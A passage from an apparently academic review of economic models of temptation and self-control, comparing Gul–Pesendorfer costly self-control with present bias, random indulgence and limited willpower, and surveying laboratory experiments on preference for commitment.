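Gul and Pesendorfer insist that preferences don't change in their model, even when a person would commit to an apple on Monday but eats a brownie on Tuesday. The person ranks combinations of a menu and a choice from it, and this ranking is the same on both days. If the brownie's v is 5, eating the apple when it is the only dessert is worth 10, eating the brownie when both are available is worth 6, and eating the apple when both are available is worth 5. On Monday, the person already prefers eating the brownie if both desserts are available, but would rather have only the apple available.

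By contrast, the two selves of a present-biased person who gives in disagree about whether to eat the brownie. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore think their model supports the conclusion, without qualification, that removing a temptation makes a person better off, whereas Strotz's model supports it only when every self gains.

Choices in this model are consistent partly because of how it describes outcomes. An apple eaten beside a brownie and an apple eaten alone count as different outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge in a footnote that they are using an idea of Machina's, who observed that some inconsistencies disappear if one defines preferences over a large enough set of outcomes. Describing outcomes this finely could, by itself, make almost any behaviour look consistent. The model has content only because its axioms rule out some rankings of menus, so it matters whether reasonable people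 have those rankings.

The model also requires people to predict their own choices correctly. Lipman and Pesendorfer state this as a separate axiom, Sophistication, under which adding an option can raise a menu's value only if the person would then choose it. In the lecture notes *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2022) works through a case where the prediction fails. A salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0. A burger has a u of 1 and a v of 9, but the person thinks its v is only 5. They can sign a contract to pay $2 if they eat the burger, which lowers its u and its v by 2 each. They expect to give in without the contract and to resist with it, so they sign. But the burger tempts them more than they expected, so they eat it and pay the $2. Their u is −1, compared with 1 if they hadn't signed.

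### Wanting more options

Set Betweenness rules out strictly preferring a merged menu to both of its parts, yet people often have this preference. Dean asks his students to choose now between menus of drinks for 1 March, when they will pick a drink. Suppose cocoa is worth 8 on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, lemonade is the reverse, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Either drink alone is worth 5 on average, and the menu with both is worth 8. Kreps's model allows for this preference. In it, adding options never makes a menu worse, and a menu's value is the average value of its best option in each situation.

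Most people presumably want flexibility sometimes and commitment at other times. The person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model has a fixed u, so they never want flexibility. *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (2018) considers someone who is unsure about both u and v, and concludes that no further restriction on menu rankings captures how such a person would add options to some menus and remove them from others. Someone who keeps the brownie on the menu may therefore be strongly tempted by it but still think they might have a good reason to want one.

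For a present-biased saver who doesn't yet know how much they will need to spend, the best commitment usually leaves some choice open. Dean describes a model of this problem by Amador, Angeletos and Werning. Under a condition on how spending needs vary, the best arrangement is a minimum savings rule, which lets the saver save any amount above the minimum.

### Guilt

Someone who expects to eat the brownie anyway might prefer a canteen without apples, so that they can enjoy it without guilt. Suppose the person whose brownie has a v of 5 also feels guilt equal to half the commitment utility they give up by not taking the best option. When the menu has both desserts, the apple is worth 5 after the cost of resisting the brownie, and the brownie is worth 4 after 2 units of guilt. They take the apple and end up with 5, less than the 6 they would get from a menu with only the brownie. This violates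 Set Betweenness, which doesn't allow a merged menu to be worse than both of its parts.

Kopylov (2012), in *Perfectionism and Choice*, studies people who avoid important tasks because they fear judging themselves harshly, and others who like having a good option available even though they never use it, such as a gym they pay for but don't visit. Set Betweenness permits this second preference, but Sophistication does not, because the gym adds value without being chosen. Kopylov's model adds the emotional costs and benefits of perfectionism to the costs of self-control.

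Noor and Ren (2022), in *Temptation and Guilt*, object to treating the avoidance of guilt as something a person really wants. If a canteen selling only brownies is worth 6 and one selling both desserts is worth 5, then a canteen selling only a dessert worth 5.5 would also beat the one selling both, although the person thinks the apple and the brownie are each better than that dessert. They also observe that avoiding guilt itself causes guilt. For example, someone who crosses the street to escape a charity collector usually feels bad about crossing. They therefore keep Gul and Pesendorfer's formula as the measure of what the person thinks best, and treat the guilt-free menu as a temptation at the earlier stage, when the person chooses between menus.

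This changes how to interpret someone's choice of a smaller menu. Noor and Ren describe a workaholic who turns off her message notifications in the evening. She may believe that she ought to be talking to her family and be removing the reminder, though she looks like someone protecting her work from distraction. In that case, a value learner that counted every such choice as an escape from temptation would wrongly conclude that she thinks she should be working. Noor and Ren suggest asking her well in advance, when she might make plans with her family that rule out working. They assume that distant temptations are weaker, and they don't test the suggestion on anyone.

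### Two snacks, or an unpredictable craving

Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up or vary at random, but set both possibilities aside to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that this excludes too much. They imagine a dieter who wants to eat broccoli. Adding chocolate cake or potato chips to the menu makes it worse, and adding both makes it worse still. Set Betweenness rules this out, because it requires the menu with both snacks to be at least as good as one of the menus with a single snack.

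In their example, broccoli has a u of 3 and each snack has a u of 0. In one version, the dieter craves salt on half of all days and sugar on the other half. The craved snack has a v of 6, the other snack 0, and broccoli 2. If cake is the only snack on the menu, the dieter gives in on sugar days and gets 0. On salt days they eat broccoli without effort and get 3, so the menu is worth 1.5 on average. With both snacks available, they give in every day and the menu is worth 0.

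In another version, both snacks tempt the dieter at once and their costs add up. The dieter always eats the broccoli, but refusing one snack costs 4 and refusing both costs 8, so a menu with one snack is worth −1 and a menu with both is worth −5. Dekel and colleagues admit it is odd that a dieter who gives in to the cake still incurs the cost of resisting the chips.

Uncertainty can also make a mildly bad option useful. If ice cream is on the menu, a dieter may want low-fat frozen yogurt there too, because on a bad day they will eat the yogurt instead of the ice cream. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a dieter who would choose broccoli over yogurt never eats yogurt when broccoli is available, so adding yogurt could only increase temptation.

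Dekel and colleagues replace Set Betweenness with two weaker axioms. The first requires every menu to contain an option that the person would be at least as happy to commit to as to keep the whole menu. The second is based on the idea that an option improves a menu only if the person sometimes chooses it. If an option that improves the menu is worse than the best one on it, the person must strictly prefer committing to the best one over keeping the menu. The value of a menu is then an average over several possible temptations, each with its own self-control cost but all with the same u.

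### When resisting gets harder

Dean points out that because Gul and Pesendorfer's cost is linear, someone who can refuse a brownie for an apple, and a sundae for a brownie, must also be able to refuse a sundae for an apple. This fails with the convex cost from the dual-self example, the square of the pull divided by 8. The person in that example can refuse the brownie for the apple and the sundae for the brownie, but eats the sundae when the menu has only the apple and the sundae, because the apple is worth 2 after the cost of resisting and the sundae is worth 3.

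The model in Noor and Takeoka's *Uphill Self-Control* (2009) has convex costs, which keep Set Betweenness but violate Independence. In this example, the apple alone is worth 10 and the menu with the apple and the brownie is worth 8. Independence requires a menu with the apple and a half chance of a brownie (otherwise an apple) to be worth 9, halfway between. But the cost of refusing the half chance is 0.5, a quarter of the cost of 2 for refusing a certain brownie, so the menu is worth 9.5.

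The tempting options on a menu might also weaken a person's self-control in general. *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2015) models the cost of resisting as the usual difference in v multiplied by a factor that rises with the strongest temptation on the menu. Suppose the brownie has a v of 3 and the factor is 1 when nothing is more tempting. The person takes the apple. If the canteen adds a doughnut with a u of 0 and a v of 5, and this raises the factor to 1.5, the apple is worth 2.5 and the brownie 3, so adding the doughnut makes the person switch from the apple to the brownie. If the factor had stayed at 1, the apple would have been worth 5 and the brownie 4, and the person would still have taken the apple.

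Noor and Takeoka cite a non-food example, an experiment by List. Some people received $10, knew that a stranger had received $5, and could give the stranger up to $5. They gave $1 on average. When others in the same position could also take $1 from the stranger, few did, but the average gift fell to zero. If people think they should share but feel tempted to be selfish, the option to take makes sharing harder. A convex cost of self-control could produce this shift. An explanation without temptation is also possible, since people may feel they have already been decent by not taking the stranger's money.

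Dean raises a different doubt about the self-control cost itself. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, two people with the same u and the same v cannot differ in willpower. He describes an alternative by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren in which each person has a stock of willpower and can choose any option whose v is below the most tempting option's by no more than that stock. They choose the one with the highest u. Someone with a stock of 5 refuses the brownie, whose v is 3, and eats the apple. They get the full 10, so removing the brownie would not raise their welfare. If the canteen adds the cheesecake, whose v is 8, they no longer have enough willpower to choose the apple, so they take the brownie and get 6. The cheesecake lowers their welfare by 4 even though they never eat it, and the whole loss comes from eating the brownie instead of the apple, not from the strain of refusing.

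## What choices can and cannot reveal about the models

Two people choose an apple over a brownie. One has enough willpower to refuse the brownie without strain and gets a value of 10 from the apple. The other incurs a self-control cost of 3, which leaves a value of 7. A canteen's sales records would be the same for both. An observer could also find out how people rank menus in advance, what they expect to choose and how often they give in to temptation. Whether this extra evidence can distinguish the models depends on how much their predictions overlap.

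### Where the models meet

The temptation model turns into Strotz's when temptation becomes too strong to resist. If every v is multiplied by 1,000, the apple's u + v is still 10, but the brownie's rises to 3,006, so the person takes the brownie and the menu is worth 6. In the limit, the person chooses by v alone and uses u only to break ties, as a Strotz agent does.

In the limit, a menu's value can jump. A canteen might make its brownie steadily less tempting, lowering its v from 3 to the apple's 0 while its u stays at 6. With an ordinary self-control cost, the menu's value rises smoothly from 7 to 10. For a Strotz agent, it stays at 6 until the brownie's v reaches 0, then jumps to 10. This is why Gul and Pesendorfer had to weaken their continuity axiom to include Strotz agents. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, find such jumps implausible and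 remove them by assuming that people are unsure how strong a temptation will be.

Present bias is a limit of the temptation model too, if the temptation takes the right form. Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2003), in the working paper *Temptation and Taxation*, suppose that a saver's long-run judgment discounts the future only by delta, but that the saver feels tempted to discount it by beta as well. Gamma (γ) is the strength of this temptation. The saver then acts as if choosing the largest value of

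(1 + γ) × enjoyment now + (1 + βγ) × δ × value of everything later

Compared with someone who feels no temptation, the saver multiplies the future by (1 + βγ)/(1 + γ). When β is 0.4, this factor falls from 1 when γ is 0 to 0.7 when γ is 1 and 0.46 when γ is 9, and it approaches 0.4 as γ grows. When β is 0, the factor is 1/(1 + γ), which links the dual-self model to present bias in a single choice. The published version (2010) shows that, over a long but finite horizon, the model contains the Phelps–Pollak–Laibson model as a special case.

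The limit also suggests which self's preferences should be used to measure welfare. Someone who always succumbs incurs no self-control cost, so their welfare is just enjoyment now plus later enjoyment discounted by delta. Beta affects what they do but not how well off they are. Krusell and colleagues describe this as judging today's welfare by the preferences of the previous period's self, which agrees with the long-run criterion from today onwards. This supports the criterion only if present bias really is a temptation that nobody can resist. The 2003 paper also warns that its equation can have several solutions when beta is above 0, and not all of them need represent sensible preferences over menus.

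### What a record of choices leaves open

If utility is logarithmic and production takes a standard form, the share that people save in this model depends on beta and γ only through the factor above, so savings data alone cannot identify beta and γ separately. Someone with a beta of 0.4 and a γ of 1 saves the same share as a present-biased person with a beta of 0.7 who never resists temptation, but only the first person incurs a self-control cost when saving.

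Choices in the canteen don't distinguish the models either. A person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model picks the item with the largest u + v, which is 10 for the apple and 9 for the brownie in the running example. Someone who felt no temptation and valued the apple at 10 and the brownie at 9 would also pick the apple, as would a Strotz agent whose urges had those values.

An observer cannot even tell from these choices which option is the temptation. Dekel and Lipman point out that the observer can pick any u and then find a v that reproduces the choices. Give the brownie a u of 10 and a v of −1, and the apple a u of 6 and a v of 4. The sums are again 9 and 10, so this person also eats the apple, but they would rather commit to the brownie and are tempted by the apple. A value learner working from sales records alone cannot rule this out, which is one case of a wider limit on learning rewards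 from behaviour.

### Costly resistance or occasional indulgence

Rankings of menus reveal more, because they show which dessert the person would commit to, but they do not show that resisting is a strain. Dekel and Lipman prove that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits random indulgence, in which the person sometimes gives in and never feels any strain.

Suppose the person at the counter takes the dessert with the largest v + λu, where λ (lambda) is how much of their earlier judgment they still have when they get there. The value of λ varies from day to day, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let M(λ) be the largest v + λu on the menu. Then M(1) is the largest u + v and M(0) is the largest v, so Gul and Pesendorfer's value of the menu is M(1) − M(0).

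When λ rises a little, M rises at a rate equal to the u of whatever the person is taking. A switch to another dessert doesn't disturb this, because the two desserts tie at the moment of switching. This is the envelope theorem, and adding up all the small rises gives

M(1) − M(0) = ∫₀¹ u(option taken at λ) dλ

Since all values of λ are equally likely, the right-hand side is the average u of what the person eats. The person with costly self-control and the person who sometimes indulges therefore agree on the value of every menu.

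In the running example, v + λu is 10λ for the apple and 3 + 6λ for the brownie. The two are equal when λ is 0.75, so the person eats the brownie three days in four and the apple one day in four. The menu is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7, the same as it is for someone who always refuses the brownie at a cost of 3. The menu values also match under the procedure for measuring v. If a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of cheesecake replaces the brownie, the indulgent person takes the lottery five days in six, and the menu is worth 6.5 to both people.

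The result doesn't cover every kind of indulgence. Toussaert gives the simple case of someone who faces no temptation on some days and succumbs on others. If they succumb on three days in four, the menu is again worth 7 to them. But if they are just as likely to succumb to a brownie with a v of only 1, they still value the menu at 7, while someone with a self-control cost values it at 9. The two models agree on every menu only if the strength of temptation varies smoothly enough, as it does when λ is uniform, so that weaker temptations cause fewer lapses.

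Mixtures in between are also possible. Suppose the brownie has a v of 6 on half of all days and 2 on the other half. The person gives in when v is 6 and gets 6, and when v is 2 they refuse at a self-control cost of 2 and get 8.

| Description of the person | Days they take the apple | Cost of refusing on those days | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pull every day | All | 3 | 7 |
| Strong pull on half of days, weak on the rest | Half | 2 | 7 |
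| Random indulgence | One in four | 0 | 7 |

Dekel and Lipman show that infinitely many descriptions like the middle one produce the same ranking of menus, each with its own prediction about lunch. But a ranking of menus fits at most one version of random indulgence. An observer who assumes random indulgence can therefore work out from Monday's rankings that this person should take the apple one day in four, and then check by counting how often they take it.

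We can distinguish the models by comparing how often people take the apple with how much they value commitment. Consider a ticket that commits the person to a lottery, with probability κ of an apple and otherwise a brownie. The ticket is worth 6 + 4κ. Someone who indulges at random is indifferent between the menu and a ticket with κ = 0.25, which is how often they take the apple from the menu. Someone who always takes the apple at a self-control cost of 3 is indifferent at the same ticket, although a ticket that matched their behaviour would be worth 10. The difference between the value of that ticket and the value of the menu is the self-control cost. More generally, Dekel and Lipman prove that if two people would commit to the same things and make the same choices from menus equally often, the one with self-control costs wants commitment more.

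This assumes that people predict their own behavior correctly. Toussaert's alternative is to ask people in advance what they expect to choose, since only someone who indulges at random expects to give in sometimes but not always.

### Willpower that runs out but costs nothing

In the limited-willpower model from Dean's lectures, a person with enough willpower to overcome the pull of the most tempting option resists it without suffering. *Willpower and Compromise Effect* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren, 2019) shows that people in this model behave as textbook theory predicts when their stock of willpower is very large, and as Strotz agents when it is very small. The model is also an extreme case of convex costs, in which self-control has no cost up to the stock and is impossible beyond it.

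Someone with enough willpower to refuse the brownie ranks the canteen's menus exactly as a person without temptation does. The limit to their willpower shows only when something more tempting appears. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer plans to rent an economy car. The temptation value v is 0 for the economy car, 2 for a mid-size car and 4 for a luxury car. With a willpower stock of 3, the customer takes the economy car if the choice is between economy and mid-size, but the mid-size car if all three are on offer. A fixed ranking by u + v can never produce this reversal, so the reversal counts against Gul and Pesendorfer's linear cost.

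A convex cost can also make an unchosen option change the choice, so this effect does not count against it. Telling the two apart takes a more unusual pattern of choices. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, recast here with desserts, the cost of refusing is the square of the pull.

| Dessert | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 5.5 | 0 |
| Yogurt | 2.5 | 1 |
| Flan | 1 | 2 |
| Fudge | 0 | 2.5 |

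A person chooses fruit over flan and yogurt over fudge, but chooses flan when offered all four, even though they rank it below both fruit and yogurt. Someone with a fixed stock of willpower would not do this. Fudge is the most tempting of the four, so if they had enough willpower to choose yogurt over fudge, they would still have enough to choose yogurt when fruit and flan are also available.

Choosing flan from the combined menu would rule out limited willpower. No such pattern rules out convex costs, because for any fixed, finite list of options a convex cost can reproduce every choice made by a person with constant willpower. Choices from menus therefore cannot prove that resisting has no cost. The ranking of menus can help, because when the person resists, a convex cost makes the menu worth less than 10 and limited willpower does not.

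Masatlioglu and colleagues use people's plans and later choices as data instead of rankings of menus, because a ranking of menus is informative only if people can predict their own temptations. Their main application concerns customers who overestimate their willpower. A firm selling to them often does best with three options: a basic one that persuades the customer to sign, a luxury one that neither side expects the customer to take, and an upgrade in between that the customer ends up buying.

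### People who misjudge their lapses

Suppose someone who indulges at random takes the apple one day in four but believes they take it three days in four. They value the menu at 9, though it gives them only 7 on average. They therefore refuse a ticket worth 8 that gives an even chance of either dessert, and lose 1 on average. An observer who trusted their ranking of menus would wrongly conclude that the brownie's v was 1 rather than 3.

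Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, turns such refusals into a test. The experimenter raises κ until the person is indifferent between the ticket and the menu, then compares that κ with how often the person actually takes the apple. Here the figures are 0.75 and 0.25, and the gap of 0.5 measures the person's naivety. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* defines naivety by the same comparison. Sophisticated people are indifferent between keeping the menu and committing to their actual distribution of choices, while naive people prefer the menu. Neither definition assumes a formula such as beta-delta, so a test based on them cannot fail merely because the experimenter chose the wrong formula. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) extend the analysis to people with self-control costs, including a version in which naivety fades over time.

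Self-control costs can distort the test in only one direction. Someone who always takes the apple at a self-control cost of 3 would give up the menu for a ticket that gives them an apple half the time, which makes them look too pessimistic about their own choices. But self-control costs can only make a menu worse than a matching ticket, so they can't explain why someone turns down a ticket that gives them an apple more often than they choose it themselves. A wish for flexibility can explain this, because someone who might have a good reason to want a brownie on Tuesday will refuse tickets to keep that option. Le Yaouanq treats this as a real threat to the method.

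His experiment avoids the problem by studying memory instead of temptation. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, he found the odds at which each participant valued a daily lottery that didn't depend on memory as much as relying on their own memory. Nobody has a good reason to want to forget, so turning down a lottery with better odds than their memory is a mistake. He classified 56 per cent of participants as naive, 29 per cent as sophisticated and 15 per cent as pessimistic. Most knew they would sometimes forget but underestimated how often. This is good evidence that the test works on individuals, but weak evidence about temptations such as brownies, since people may judge their memory more or less accurately than their self-control.

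Naivety and strain can also cancel out. Suppose a person expects to refuse the brownie every day at a cost of 3, and so values the menu at 7. In fact the brownie's v is 5 on three days in four, and they eat it on those days and take the apple on the rest. They are indifferent between the menu and a ticket with a κ of 0.25, which matches how often they take the apple. Le Yaouanq's test would therefore classify them as perfectly sophisticated and indulging at random, although they are naive and find self-control costly. Only their stated expectation would reveal the error.

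### Which data separate which models

The table applies each model to the menu with both desserts, on a scale where the apple alone is worth 10 and the brownie alone is worth 6. The last row describes a person whose naivety and strain cancel out.

| Model | Choice on one day | Value of the menu | Expected choice | Days with a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | Apple | 10 | Apple | None |
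| Present bias, beta 0.7 | Apple | 10 | Apple | None |
| Limited willpower, stock of 5 | Apple | 10 | Apple | None |
| Self-control cost, brownie's v of 3 | Apple | 7 | Apple | None |
| Present bias, beta 0.4, sophisticated | Brownie | 6 | Brownie | All |
| Present bias, beta 0.4, naive | Brownie | 10 | Apple | All |
| Random indulgence | Either | 7 | Apple one day in four | Three in four |
| Self-control cost, naive | Either | 7 | Apple | Three in four |

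All three of the last columns are needed to tell these people apart. Without the value of the menu, the person who strains to refuse looks like the people who refuse easily. Without the expected choice, the last two rows are identical. Without the frequency of lapses, a naive person with self-control costs looks like one who always resists. Together, the columns separate everyone except the people in the first three rows, whom this brownie doesn't harm. Other desserts would separate those three. The cheesecake with a v of 8 would make the person with limited willpower take the brownie, and a dessert that gave 8 now and nothing later would make the person with a beta of 0.7 lapse.

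Collecting all three columns from one person is difficult because people who prefer the shorter menu usually get it, so nobody sees whether they would have given in to the temptation. Toussaert's laboratory experiment leaves it partly to chance whether people get the menu they asked for, so some who wanted the temptation removed have to face it anyway.

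## Laboratory experiments that compare menus

Toussaert ran her experiment with 120 people at New York University to see how people who want a temptation removed behave when they have to face it anyway.

### A secret story and a dull job

Finding something that tempts people in a laboratory is hard. Web browsing works badly because people can browse freely at home. Toussaert instead used participants' curiosity about the other people in the room. Everyone began by writing down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of the group and looked surprised. At the end, people left one at a time, so anyone who hadn't read the story had little chance to ask about it.

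Participants watched a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times in 45 minutes, at random moments, they had to type in the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story could earn money for only four of the five answers, chosen at random.

The three menus correspond to those at the canteen. The "no story" menu, like the apple alone, removed the story and paid for all five answers. The "story only" menu, like the brownie alone, guaranteed the story and paid for four. The "open" menu, like the counter with both desserts, let people decide during the job.

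People ranked the menus, with ties allowed. Half the time they got the open menu regardless of their ranking. Otherwise a draw decided which menu they got, and if they had ranked the menus without ties, their first choice had a 50 per cent chance, their second 30 per cent and their last 20 per cent. Someone who ranked "no story" first and "open" second therefore had about a 65 per cent chance of getting the open menu and having to face the story. It was still best to rank the menus honestly, because moving a menu up the list raised the chance of getting it.

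Ranking menus is free, so some people may rank one above another even when they have no real preference. To check, Toussaert asked how much they would give to get their first choice instead of their second, and their second instead of their last. Some people answered in money, up to 50 cents, and others in extra minutes of the job, up to 10. She included time because earlier experimenters had found that people who accept commitment for free rarely pay for it. The results were similar, with people offering something in 70 per cent of the comparisons in money and 75 per cent of those in time.

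To learn what people expected to do, she also paid them $2 for correctly guessing whether someone with the same ranking would read the story, and separately asked how likely they were to read it themselves. She didn't pay them to predict their own choice because that would give them a reason to make the prediction come true.

### What people ranked and what they did

| Ranking | Who would have it | By ranking alone | After willingness to pay |
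|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then open, then story only | Self-control type | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story, then open and story only tied | Present-biased person who foresees a certain lapse | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story and open tied, then story only | Person with no temptation, or a naive one | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Open, then no story, then story only | Person who would rather not read but wants the option | 20.8% | 10.8% |
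| No story, then story only, then open | Person who expects guilt | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Any other | | 25.0% | 25.0% |

If people had answered at random, each of the 13 possible rankings would have come up 7.7 per cent of the time. The self-control type's ranking was more than four times as common as that. Of the 43 people who gave it, 25 were willing to pay something to have no story rather than the open menu. Three others who had first tied those two menus also paid, which brings the stricter count to 28. On average, the 43 offered 14 cents to have no story rather than the open menu, and 31 cents to have the open menu rather than the story for certain. The second offer makes sense only if they expected to resist the story at least some of the time.

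Only three people gave the ranking that present bias predicts for someone who is sure they will give in. A naive present-biased person would rank the "no story" and "open" menus equally. After accounting for willingness to pay, 36 people had that ranking. Of the 28 who could choose whether to read the story, three read it, so naive lapses were also rare.

Of the 43 self-control types, 42 guessed that someone like them would not read the story. Of the 43, 27 were randomly assigned the open menu, and one read the story. Of the other 60 people with the open menu, 15 read it. Under the stricter classification, one in 16 self-control types read it, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

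Gul and Pesendorfer's theory explains the other participants less well. Twenty-five people preferred not reading to reading but still ranked the open menu first. Their preference for flexibility was often slight, since 15 of them would not pay even a cent for it, and only two of the 21 who got the open menu read the story. But ranking the open menu above both of the others still violates Set Betweenness, as does ranking it below both. At least 49 of the 120 participants violated the axiom in their rankings, and at least 30 still did when willingness to pay is taken into account. The theory fits the largest single group but is wrong about a quarter to two-fifths of the participants.

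### Strain or the odd lapse

As Dekel and Lipman's result implies, the self-control ordering could also come from random indulgence. What makes people pay for commitment can help to separate the two. For someone who indulges at random, removing the story is worth

chance of reading × (u of not reading − u of reading)

and for someone with a self-control cost who always resists, it is worth

v of reading − v of not reading

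In the first formula, a person who is certain to resist the story pays nothing, and the price rises with the chance that they will give in. In the second, the price depends on how tempting the story is, and a person may pay even if they will never read it.

Among the 43 self-control types, 28 said they were very unlikely to read the story, and they offered 15 cents on average to remove it. The 15 who were less sure offered 13 cents. Offers differed more by interest in the story. The 23 people who were at least somewhat interested offered 20 cents, and the other 20 offered 7. Because people who were more interested also thought themselves more likely to read it, Toussaert included both measures in a regression. The link between interest and offers grew stronger, and people who were more confident of resisting offered, if anything, slightly more.

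Neither formula predicts that confident people pay more. She suggests that people with milder self-control problems may be more likely to notice or admit them, and that arranging to avoid a temptation may itself take some self-control.

This is the experiment's best evidence for a cost of resisting, but it comes from only 43 people. The correlation between willingness to pay and the stated chance of reading was −0.08, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.37 to 0.23. Only one of 27 people lapsed, but the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent. Toussaert also estimated how much money each person could expect to lose by facing the story. The average was very close to what people would pay to avoid it, as random indulgence would predict. Across individuals, the two amounts were almost unrelated, which counts against random indulgence, though she warns that her estimate of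 the loss is noisy and that a large correlation remains possible.

### A weak pull and a short afternoon

The story may not have been very tempting once the task began. Of the fifteen people who faced the open menu and had said they would rather read the story than not, only six read it. Toussaert suggests that the task may have been too short or too absorbing for many people to give in. If so, some of those who didn't read the story may have felt little temptation, and the low rate of lapses is weaker evidence of costly self-control than it seems. They may still have dreaded a struggle beforehand, since the ranking reflects what they expected rather than what they felt during the task.

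She looked for signs of a struggle with temptation by comparing how well people did the job with and without access to the story. Of those without access, 51.7 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, against 32.2 per cent of those with the open menu. But people who had asked for no access were more likely to be given that menu, and they may have been more diligent workers. After she controlled for each person's chance of getting each menu, the gap was still about 19 percentage points, but only marginally significant. For three of her four ways of identifying people whose plans or wishes conflicted with reading the story, the gap in perfect scores was significant among those people and small among the rest. She found no such pattern in the number of correct answers.

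People with the open menu gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers, a loss of about 80 cents at $2 per answer, but the self-control types offered only 14 cents on average to avoid it. Either they greatly underestimated how much the story would distract them, or the real effect is much smaller than the estimate. If the story lowers people's earnings by distracting them, they also have a reason to remove it even if resisting it takes no effort. Toussaert treats this distraction as one form the self-control cost might take, alongside the discomfort of facing the temptation, and her data don't separate the two.

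Toussaert's experiment took less than two hours, participants could offer at most 50 cents for a swap, and the only activities were the job and the story. She thinks costly self-control may describe settings with so little uncertainty and delay better than it describes a year of trying to save. She notes that reading the story had an explicit price, which probably made people more willing to commit. In a companion study of people in a weight-loss challenge, she found a similar spread of rankings over lunch vouchers that did or didn't cover unhealthy food, but she did not observe what they ate.

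### An envelope about a charity

A larger experiment that used the same three menus with a different temptation provides the most direct check on these results. In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) analysed data from 662 Americans, whom he recruited online and invited to two sessions a day or two apart. He pre-registered the design by filing it publicly in advance.

In the first session, people could take a $4 bonus. For 15 per cent of them, taking it cut a charity donation by $15, but nobody knew whether they were in that group. Ninety-one per cent took the money. They then learnt that in the second session they could pay between 25 cents and $1 to open a virtual envelope and find out whether they had cost the charity anything. They had already made their decision, so the information could not help them choose. The menus were no envelope, an envelope that opened automatically,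 and a choice on the day of whether to open it.

Roy-Chowdhury made participants confirm every strict preference by completing a short, tedious task, to keep them from stating preferences they didn't have. He then asked how much they would pay, up to 50 cents, to keep their first choice ranked above their second. Half the participants got to choose on the day regardless of the preferences they had stated.

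| | Story experiment | Envelope experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 120 | 662 |
| Time between ranking and choice | Under two hours | One or two days |
| Self-control ordering | 35.8% | 38.4% |
| Self-control ordering, backed by willingness to pay | 23.3% | 16% |
| Ordering of someone sure to give in | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Open choice ranked above both alternatives | 34.2% | 17.7% |
| Self-control types who gave in when they faced the choice | 1 of 27 | 2 of 105 |

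The agreement in the third row is encouraging because a stranger's story and a guilty conscience have little in common as temptations. Few people gave in over a longer gap either, which partly addresses the concern about testing people in a single afternoon. The menu ranking expected of someone sure to give in was more common here, but 27 of the 29 people with that ranking who faced the choice left the envelope shut, contrary to the present-bias model's interpretation. Some may have ranked the last two menus equally just to avoid another round of the tedious task, since the design made the difference between them matter little.

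Roy-Chowdhury used the time people spent on the page with the envelope as a sign of strain. People who had ranked the last two menus equally took 18 seconds on average, against 13 for those with the self-control ordering. Among people whom the envelope tempted, taking 10 seconds longer to decide was associated with having offered roughly 70 per cent more, a day earlier, to avoid the decision. He calls his data "basically unequivocal" in their support for Gul and Pesendorfer, but that is too strong, because people with the self-control ordering were the quickest among the common rankings. They were quicker even than people who had declined to commit and whom he classifies as untempted (16 seconds). The slowest were those who wanted to keep their options open, at up to 26 seconds. Time on the page seems to measure indecision at least as much as resistance to temptation.

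The written comments are also mixed. Among people with the self-control ordering who explained why they wanted no envelope, about half seemed to want to avoid the strain of deciding, and half seemed to fear that they would open it. That fear sounds like random indulgence, even though almost none of them gave in.

Calling the envelope a temptation raises a further problem. Several people wrote that the offer would prolong their guilt about taking the bonus. Some of them may have thought they ought to find out what they had done. On Noor and Ren's account of guilt, those people gave in to a temptation when they asked for no envelope.

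### Videos that most people wouldn't pay to remove

Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, paid 409 Americans 50 cents for each row of blurry Greek letters they copied correctly in 15 minutes. After a first round without distractions, participants learnt that in the next round YouTube videos from categories they had chosen would play in pop-up windows and appear below the task. They could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer raised the chance of removal, but never above half, so 383 people still had to work with the videos there.

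Sixty per cent offered nothing to avoid the videos, and the average offer was about 11 cents. Of those who faced the videos, 60 people (16 per cent) clicked on at least one, and about half of those spent less than 10 seconds on YouTube. People had predicted, on average, a 13 per cent chance of clicking, which was close to the actual rate. They also expected to complete about 1.1 fewer correct rows because of the videos. Only one of the two rounds counted for payment, so the expected loss was around 28 cents. The average offer therefore did not cover even the money people expected to lose, let alone include anything extra for relief from strain.

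The averages hide errors in both directions. Ek and Samahita compared each person's offer with their actual loss of earnings and found that 19 per cent had offered too much and 48 per cent too little. To allow for mental effort, they then counted people as offering too much only if they had overestimated their losses and had not found the videos harder to ignore than they expected. By that measure 17 per cent had offered too much, and a similar test suggested that 24 per cent had offered too little. *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023), the published version, also attributes excessive offers to people being too pessimistic about how they would perform.

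Their data give little support to the idea that an ignored temptation slows people down. Between the two rounds, people who faced the videos improved by 2.4 rows and people without them by 2.7, a difference well within what chance could produce. Only 26 people had the videos removed, and they tended to be those who had offered the most, so this result does not overturn the gap in the story experiment. Still, it makes that gap harder to treat as a general cost of resisting temptation.

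Ek and Samahita didn't ask people how they ranked a session in which they had to watch the videos, so we can't tell how many were self-control types. Houser and colleagues' web-browser experiment can't identify self-control types either, because people who paid to remove the browser no longer had to resist it.

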